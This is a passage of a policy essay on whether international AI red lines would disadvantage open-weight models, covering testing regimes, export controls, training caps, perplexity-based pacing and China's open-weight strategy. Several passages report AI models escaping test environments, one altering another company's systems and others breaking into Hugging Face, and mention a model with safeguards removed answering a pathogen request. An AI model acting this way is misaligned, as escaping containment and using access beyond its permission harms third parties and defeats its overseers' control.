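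A use prohibition applies to users, so it places no obligations on either open or closed developers. However, the prohibition is easier to break with an open model. A closed provider keeps records of its customers' requests, which investigators can ask for, while someone running a downloaded model at home creates no such records. A use prohibition also works mainly by deterrence and punishment, which is a reasonable approach to fraud but a poor one to an attack that could kill millions.

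If negotiators exempted open-weight models from a limit on what a model can do with its safeguards off, a closed lab whose model failed the test could not legally rent it out. The lab could make the model lawful by posting the weights for everyone.

### What the testing proposals leave open

Most of the industry's drafts belong in the third row. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei welcomed recent industry proposals to test the most capable models, open or closed, from any country. He didn't name the proposals, but they probably include plans from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan, and that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

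The result might resemble FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry and the administration could soon agree on a similar body for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published a week after Constantin's article. FINRA's members fund it. If the richest labs funded an AI version, they would probably have a say in which tests count, and few open-weight developers could match their contributions.

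In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules tied to capability, including evaluation "gates" before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This goes beyond testing, since a gate implies that some models will fail. If testers score each model in the form the public would get, the gate limits residual risk. If they remove the safeguards first, it is a stricter limit on the model's underlying capability. A law requiring that "all models must pass an evaluation before deployment" could mean either.

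Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a category. But in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on dangerous models that fail them, whether open or closed.

MacCarthy also answers the objection that requiring safeguards is pointless when anyone can strip them out of an open model. He points out that closed models can lose their protections too, through fine-tuning for example, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the protections out. That is a fair argument for requiring safeguards, but it doesn't show that a test with the safeguards in place measures the danger, and one of his own examples suggests that such a test doesn't. Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to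 make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. It is unclear whether the answer would have worked, but a tester who had examined only the original model might have recorded a refusal. MacCarthy doesn't specify whether testers should remove the safeguards first, and the result for an open model may depend on that.

### The White House exemption

The administration's voluntary review, which exempts open-weight models, is an example of the fifth clause in practice. MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against threatened restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks they "overshot", because opposing a ban doesn't require exempting anyone from safety checks.

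MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing the newer model from the same checks merely for that reason. Cybersecurity researchers reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

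The example is a little less clear-cut than MacCarthy suggests. Ramkumar reported that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, and that companies and the White House might interpret the review's "state-of-the-art" standard differently. MacCarthy's larger point still holds for a model that would otherwise qualify for review. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had warned of a similar two-tier system in Europe, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones are released with little.

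It isn't even certain which open models the exemption covers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Ramkumar and Hess, 2026) describes it as covering models from US companies, while MacCarthy understood the review to exclude Chinese models too. Outsiders can't check the unpublished text, and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. An open developer may be better off under a strict limit that it can read than under a generous exemption that officials can reinterpret in private.

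### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States had earlier written an exemption for open weights into a regulation. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a broad rule on exports of AI technology. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered "certain advanced closed-weight" models.

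Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that the control began at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning. Sending the weights of such a model to any other country would have required a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that officials would have presumed approval for companies based in certain favoured countries and refusal for everyone else. American export regulations don't cover published technology, so the control didn't apply to open weights. A company that needed a licence to copy its model to a data centre in Brazil could therefore have posted the same file online, for anyone in Brazil to download, without one.

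A second exemption covered closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. The Commerce Department reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger open one. The exemption wrote the idea of marginal risk into law, and every improvement in open models would have freed more closed models from control. The threshold for control could only have risen, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

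The department defended its treatment of open weights by saying that their economic and social benefits "currently" outweighed their risks, which left it room to treat future releases differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

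The framework is therefore useful as a drafting example, but it provides no evidence of how such a rule would work in practice. It does contradict one version of the objection, that governments regulating by capability or compute will necessarily burden open developers, because it burdened only closed ones. But its drafters could easily exempt open models because the strongest at the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were well below the threshold. Exempting open weights is much harder once they have reached the level that worries officials.

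### Releasing by tiers

The five clauses are all written as if a developer either publishes a model to the world or keeps it on its own servers. Özcan and colleagues propose steps in between. They would leave most models open by default and would not withdraw existing ones, many of which might count as low-risk. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, the developer could still let credentialed researchers download it. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which they use the model without getting its weights.

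Vetted downloads have been compared to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive genetic and health data with approved scientists who must keep it secure. Under such a scheme, the company with the 60% model could not post it publicly, but a virology laboratory might get a copy and a software start-up might get sandbox access.

The arrangement depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Vetting and monitoring are also expensive, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers who care about openness to pay for them, which a start-up may not be able to afford. A company that wants open weights so that no supplier can cut it off also gains little from a sandbox, because the operator can close it.

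Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They regard this as a natural consequence of taking risk seriously, and possibly the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it. In saying so, they concede much of the objection's fourth step. Their scheme would not prevent a red line from eventually leaving the strongest models to closed firms, but it would delay that point and give researchers some access afterward.

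### Marginal risk as a legal test

Defenders of open release would rather judge a model by how much danger it adds than by how dangerous it is. This is sensible for analysis, but a court or an inspector would first have to know what to compare the model with. For example, a rule might let a release add at most 10 percentage points to the share of forbidden requests that people can already get help with. The figures below are invented, except the model's 60%, which comes from the earlier example.

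| Baseline | Help already available | What the 60% model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed services as the public gets them | 1% | 59 points | Forbidden |
| Search engines and textbooks | 5% | 55 points | Forbidden |
| Best open model on the day the treaty took effect | 25% | 35 points | Forbidden |
| Best open model today | 52% | 8 points | Allowed |

Lawmakers have already made different choices. California's SB 53 doesn't let a developer cite what other foundation models reveal, an approach closest to the second row. The proposed FRONTIER Act doesn't count weapons help that is "otherwise publicly available", which might put it in the last row. The Diffusion Framework also took the last row's approach, though for the benefit of closed models.

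Fixing the baseline at a date, as in the third row, prevents a series of small steps from adding up to a large one. This works as long as everyone who can build such models has joined the treaty. If a developer outside it published a 55% model, the members' developers would be bound by a limit that no longer protected anybody. A sensible draft would let the members raise the baseline by vote in that case, but not because one of their own developers had broken the rule.

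The result also depends on who does the measuring. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and organisations such as Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards and that independent audits should be mandatory. Özcan and colleagues would rely on the national AI safety institutes, though they admit that these have very different priorities. They suggest copying the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess whether new chemistry affects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

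Independent measurement matters more to open developers than to closed ones. To show that its model adds little to what closed models can do, an open developer needs results from closed models with their safeguards off, which only the models' owners can produce. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with an unprotected version of o3, but Mistral or Z.ai could not have made that comparison. A law requiring each developer to prove its model's marginal risk would therefore benefit companies that also own strong closed models, even though the test appears to favour open release. Published comparisons by government testers would remove most of that advantage.

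When the evidence is thin, as it usually is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government has to prove that a release adds danger, most releases will go ahead, and the proof may arrive after someone has misused the model. If the developer has to prove that a release adds no danger, few frontier releases will go ahead, because nobody can rule out methods of misuse that haven't been invented.

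A fair-minded regulator might still set the burden differently for open and closed releases, as another invented example illustrates. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would enable an attack costing $10 billion, and six more months of testing would show whether it would. Waiting costs users $200 million. Publishing the weights at once carries an expected loss of $500 million, so the regulator should wait. A closed lab could launch the same model and withdraw it when the trouble started. If that prevented nine-tenths of the damage, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the lab should launch. Waiting is the better choice for the open release if the chance of an attack is above 2%, and for the closed release only if it is above 20%.

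In the United States, the First Amendment might limit regulators' choice of who carries the burden of proof, though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. For film censorship, the Supreme Court in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required the censor to carry the burden of proof and to allow a prompt decision by a court. Applied to model weights, these protections would let a government delay a release briefly while it made its case, but not leave a developer waiting indefinitely for permission. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, with suspension orders that expire and that the government would have to justify if challenged.

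### Moving the line afterwards

Red lines are supposed to be permanent, but people choose the measurements that mark them and can choose badly. In a research agenda for the red lines campaign, a researcher at CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, admits that some red lines could do more harm than good. OpenAI worried about releasing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but in hindsight it would probably have been a mistake to ban models at the level of its successor, GPT-3. The researcher doesn't want to "cry wolf too soon", though the agenda also calls the caution of the time reasonable given what people knew.

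A treaty that banned every model at GPT-3's level or above would have outlawed BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, along with today's far better free models. Anyone could download BLOOM by July 2022, and no catastrophe followed. Open developers can cite this as support for their objection, since the mistaken ban would have hit them.

The example shows that a line needs some way to move, but not that every line drawn now would be equally mistaken. GPT-3 could not attack a simulated company network from start to finish, while Kimi K3 did so once in ten attempts. To allow for this, campaigners at CeSIA suggest keeping the technical definition out of the treaty and giving it to an expert body, which could update it as the science changed. Aviation and nuclear regulators also enforce numerical limits on risk that they could have set a little higher or lower.

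Revising the limit later works better when it was set too low than when it was set too high. If the members set it too low, the experts can raise it, and a developer that withheld its weights can publish them. Users lose the time in between. If the members set it too high and it is later lowered, closed labs can add protection or withdraw the product. Open developers can hold back their next model, but the ones already published stay available. A marginal-risk test with a moving baseline makes this problem worse. Each approved release raises the baseline, so returning to an earlier one would forbid new models no more dangerous than those already on people's computers.

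That is an argument for setting the limit for open release too low at first and raising it later, provided that someone does raise it. Developers have reason to doubt that anyone would. International bodies often need broad agreement to change anything, and members whose closed firms benefit from the limit would have little incentive to agree. A drafter could instead make the limit expire after, say, two years unless the members renew it. Those who want to keep it would then have to produce evidence that it was still necessary.

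### Weights already in circulation

Whatever clause the negotiators choose, some models above the red line may already be public, and somebody will break the rule by publishing another. In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, 2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma ask whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a national ban would be futile because copies spread across the world in minutes. Law-abiding American companies would lose the model, while criminals abroad would still download it. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. He would enforce a ban through the businesses that most users depend on. People who want a large model usually get it from a site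 such as Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies would not look for it there.

MacCarthy's proposal would probably work best against the biggest models, which need far more computing power than most people own. It would work less well against smaller models that fit on a laptop. Hosting sites would also have to recognise a banned model after someone had altered it. A site can block an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves would catch a lightly retrained version, but not a new model trained on the banned one's answers.

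Such a ban would most reliably stop legitimate businesses, which is why Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models. MacCarthy's version is better justified, since it would apply only to models that had failed a safety test. Taking those models down would reduce casual misuse, but it too would do little to stop a state or a well-funded group with its own computers, and these are the users best able to do harm with a frontier model.

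Export controls have a similar limit. They can still work on unpublished weights or on chips, but not on published weights, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The rule on remote access to chips that took effect in November 2026 is a control on chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not refer to openness, but many of the companies it affects publish their weights.

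Substitutes also appear quickly. Lawfare observed that the June order against Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Within two days, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and the city government of Rio de Janeiro had published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither matched the models Anthropic had switched off, but customers who only needed a reliable model had new options.

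In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would at least give those customers a better substitute, but it wouldn't affect someone who preferred the unsafe model.

MacCarthy concludes that the real obstacle is jurisdiction, since American law cannot reach hosting sites, developers and users abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He would make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, and thinks the current exemption gives away a bargaining chip. In July, Beijing was itself considering export restrictions that could cover open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). MacCarthy's condition would put pressure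 on a foreign developer that also sells hosted access to Americans, but much less on one that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States.

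## Does a limit on building, rather than releasing, answer the objection?

MacCarthy's testing condition, like the clauses before it, takes effect after somebody has built a dangerous model. Supporters of red lines can reply that a true red line forbids anyone to build the system. In the 10% example, no company would have trained the 60% model, so no closed lab could sell access to it while an open rival had to hold it back. Closed labs reach each new level of ability some months before open developers, so the line would stop them first and would not put open developers at a disadvantage.

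Whether a real agreement would work that way depends on what happens to models that already exist, whether the limit covers models that companies keep for internal use, and what a developer must show before it can go further.

### A treaty that caps training

The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would hold AI roughly where it is until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

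The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. It is low enough to rule out many models that people can already download:

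| Model | Access | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 4×10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 5×10^24 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 3.8×10^25 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 66 |

Nobody could legally train any of these models again, so open developers would lose a great deal, but closed labs would lose at least as much.

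To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in monitored facilities. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their combined memory is 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. A hospital or start-up could therefore keep running most of today's downloadable models on its own machines.

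The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since otherwise models trained within the limit would keep improving. This research is harder to police than chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories worldwide make the key component of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. He called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

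Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It would also shift power to the executive council governing the agreement, whose initial members would be the United States and China, rather than disperse it. A developer in a third country would need the coalition's approval for a medium-sized training run. Objectors who worry about a few firms controlling AI may not be much reassured by two governments controlling it instead.

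### Would a freeze preserve the leaders' lead?

Scher cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, and describes it as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while trying to stop everyone else from getting them. Objectors could say a halt on training would work the same way, because companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep selling them and nobody else could train a competitor.

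If all large training stopped on a given day, each developer would keep the models it had, and the gap of about 8 points between closed and open models on Epoch AI's index would last as long as the halt did. A ceiling on ability would not preserve the gap, because open developers would catch up within months.

Better methods could narrow the gap between open developers and the leaders. If, for illustration, the computing power needed to match a given model fell by two-thirds each year, an open developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-5 in just under four years. But the research restrictions are meant to prevent that kind of progress, so the better they work, the longer the leaders stay ahead.

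A freeze would lock in the closed labs' lead, but this harm is smaller than the one objectors predict from limits on release. The gap would stay near 8 points instead of growing to perhaps 20 in a year, and several closed labs and the existing open models would still compete for customers.

Governments could remove even this advantage by making companies retire models above the line. MIRI's researchers want people to keep using current AI, but when Scher argued for allowing this in August 2025, his reason was that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If somebody had, he said, the line would have to move. Since then, models that OpenAI was testing have broken into Hugging Face. A treaty drafted today might therefore have to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones. The restrictions on use would fall mostly on closed labs, because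 nobody can recall published models.

### Pacing by agreement among the labs

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition that Amodei signed, is much less specific and does not propose a limit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for government help with tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

The signatories wanted that help because of what they called "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six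 months. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a one-sided pause by American closed labs would favour open models.

In November OpenAI's leaders proposed what such an agreement might limit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist and another signatory of the July statement, suggested measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well they predict text (lower is better). The tester runs the model on a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token (word fragment) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

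GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not to cross it until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

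Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a lab that followed the safeguards requirement would sometimes have to stop, but nobody can tell when until the labs agree on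 a number.

### What Kaplan's reply means for open models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, labs can game it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. He thinks that may be more dangerous.

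GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, at about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the capability index in Kaplan's post and GPT-4o scores 127, because OpenAI trained o1 further after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, unless a change in how the company splits text into tokens distorts the comparison.

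Labs are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so that the values of −ln(probability) add up to 900 for each. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second looks much closer to a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. Scoring per character would remove this distortion, but the labs would still have to test on the same text, and each currently tests on its own code.

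Such a limit would be easier to enforce on open developers than on closed ones. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a published pretrained model, while outsiders have to trust a closed lab's figure or gain access inside the company. Kaplan's post raises the option of embedding evaluators in the labs, which neither OpenAI essay mentions.

Publishing weights also lets other people do the later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models gain on Epoch AI's index when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. They improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He concludes that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which he doubts. A developer could therefore publish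 a model that met the limit, and others could make it considerably more capable without breaking the rule. Closed labs could improve their own models in the same way, so a cap would slow both kinds of developer without stopping either.

### Internal models and trusted labs

A closed lab can benefit from a model it never sells. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Willison reports that Anthropic writes 80% of its code with its own coding tool and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. If a limit applied only to released models, these companies could use stronger ones internally to improve the products they were still allowed to sell.

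The MIRI treaty would cover models that labs keep internal, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever training took place. The OpenAI proposal limits progress as well as release, so as written it covers internal models too, but OpenAI would report its own score. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. A lab may therefore stop voluntarily, but outsiders could not rely on that.

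The conditions for crossing the limit are a more serious problem for the reply. Pachocki's milestone could be scientific, such as a reliable way to tell what any model is trying to do, and everyone could cross the limit once researchers had reached it. Altman and Brockman instead want a demonstration that safeguards "are in place". If each developer has to demonstrate its own, a closed lab can show that it monitors every copy of its model, but an open developer can't. The limit on building would then become the residual-risk rule that objectors oppose, because only closed labs could go past it.

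A licence would have much the same effect if regulators gave it to companies they trusted. Six large AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence with Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord gives the companies no exclusive rights, but if a later law let only its signatories train beyond a set limit, it would reserve the frontier for a few established firms.

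### Can competitors agree to slow down?

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs allege that this was an illegal agreement between competitors that would make subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence that the coordination had begun by July.

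The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint therefore concerns private pacts and would not apply to a limit set by law or treaty. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the labs need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

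According to Kaplan, labs could "individually" adopt common limits under Pachocki's plan. Separate commitments might be easier to defend in court than a joint contract, but the plaintiffs already treat public statements of support as an agreement.

The subscribers and the defenders of open models both distrust rules that the biggest labs write for themselves, but they fear different harms. The subscribers expect the product they pay for to improve more slowly. Open developers would at first gain from a pact that bound only its members, because they could catch up with the closed labs and then pass them. The danger to open developers is that the members would then have a strong commercial reason to ask governments to impose the same limit on everybody.

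### Which red lines survive the objection?

The objection is strongest against a limit on release and weakest against a limit on systems that nobody has built.

| Form of the limit | Who has to stop | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No release without adequate safeguards | Mostly open developers | Yes |
| No building past a threshold until the developer shows its own safeguards | Everyone at first, then mostly open developers | Yes, once closed labs start to pass |
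| No new large training runs, while existing models stay in use | Everyone | Partly, because the leaders keep their lead |
| No building of a system that nobody yet has, without exceptions | Everyone, closed labs first | No |

Among the examples from the Global Call's organisers, the proposed bans on *developing* systems that replicate themselves or that people cannot shut down come closest to the last row. The bans on *deploying* systems that help with weapons of mass destruction and on the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents belong in the first row. Rewriting the cyberattack example as a ban on building would not move it to the last row, because several companies already have models that can carry out a simulated network attack from start to finish. The reply therefore works best for abilities that no model has yet, such as unsupervised self-improvement, and much less well for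 the misuse that prompted most of the restrictions in 2026.

Some companies accept this distinction. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that most developers and open-source models at roughly 2025 capability levels should face minimal new burdens, but that governments would need to coordinate on superintelligence. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter, while its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are compatible if the limit is set far enough above the capabilities of published models.

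Most of the objectors have not addressed a limit that would stop closed labs first. The AI Frontiers commentator could probably accept one, since the essay allows restrictions as a last resort. Mensch's principle that lawmakers should regulate uses and leave the technology alone would rule out such a limit, whoever had to stop first. The open-weights letter's request to tie protections to demonstrated harms would also rule it out if governments applied the request strictly, because an unbuilt system cannot have harmed anyone.

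## Does China's open-weight strategy stand in the way of international limits?

Any international limit on advanced models would need China's agreement to work, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest models that anyone can download. If Beijing stayed out, developers elsewhere would withhold their weights and users would download a comparable Chinese model instead. Open release has served China well, which is why sceptics expect Beijing to stay out, but only some of the benefits depend on publishing models with dangerous abilities.

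### Why the companies publish

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, Z.ai's director of product, said the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had shown that a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from hosted access and partnerships. Li also thought Z.ai could enter the American market only by releasing its weights, because customers there don't accept a Chinese company's API. Customers that run the weights on their own computers don't have to send their data to China.

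Scarce chips are another reason to publish weights. Webster explains that a start-up with limited computing power struggles to serve users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users, and the start-up may still get paid. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's own API revenue has reportedly tripled since the release, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

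Companies with plenty of their own computing power have been less open. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a huge cloud business, has kept some of its best Qwen models closed. In January 2026, Chinese media described a split inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba resumed publishing its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. The state tolerated all of these choices. China's open-weight strategy is therefore partly just what several companies find profitable, and they could stop publishing weights on their own initiative, as Meta did for a time.

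### What the state gains

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Benchmarks show a lag of months, and Liang had reasons to stress a shortage to investors. But American companies do spend far more. Cheung and Wang cite figures showing that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing weights makes up for a little of the difference, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models at their own expense.

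Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. A chipmaker that has a model's weights can adapt its products to run the model well. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day, Sharma reports. Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software platform most AI developers use. Liang believes Chinese products are quickly eroding that advantage, although he estimates it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

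The Chinese state also uses open-weight models, because ministries, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline, train it further on classified data and know that nobody can switch it off. A foreign closed model offers none of this. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but its owner could still withdraw it.

The Chinese government knows the risks of publishing model weights. At a meeting that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, a Peking University researcher warned that once weights are public, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they go. A senior engineer at Zhipu was less worried. He told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing today's largest models changes little, because few people have enough computers to threaten China with them, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. His company publishes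 weights, and his argument depends on models staying expensive to run.

### Customers in other countries

Worldwide downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest family on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen.

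Sharma compares this with the way the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE won customers in developing countries. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit for a national network, without asking the government to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had given up so much bargaining power that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

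Sharma concedes that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep it forever and run it on any suitable computer. She thinks the dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and training programmes around the model, and above all from the next release, which only the developer can provide. Some countries are already hedging, and Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on a mix of Chinese and American base models.

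Some Chinese academics hope the country's models will bring it influence over rules as well as sales. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, writes that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them, an approach he calls "using technology to carry rules". If he is right, China could use its models to spread a safety rule it liked just as easily as to resist one it disliked.

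### Xi's speech and the organisation in Shanghai

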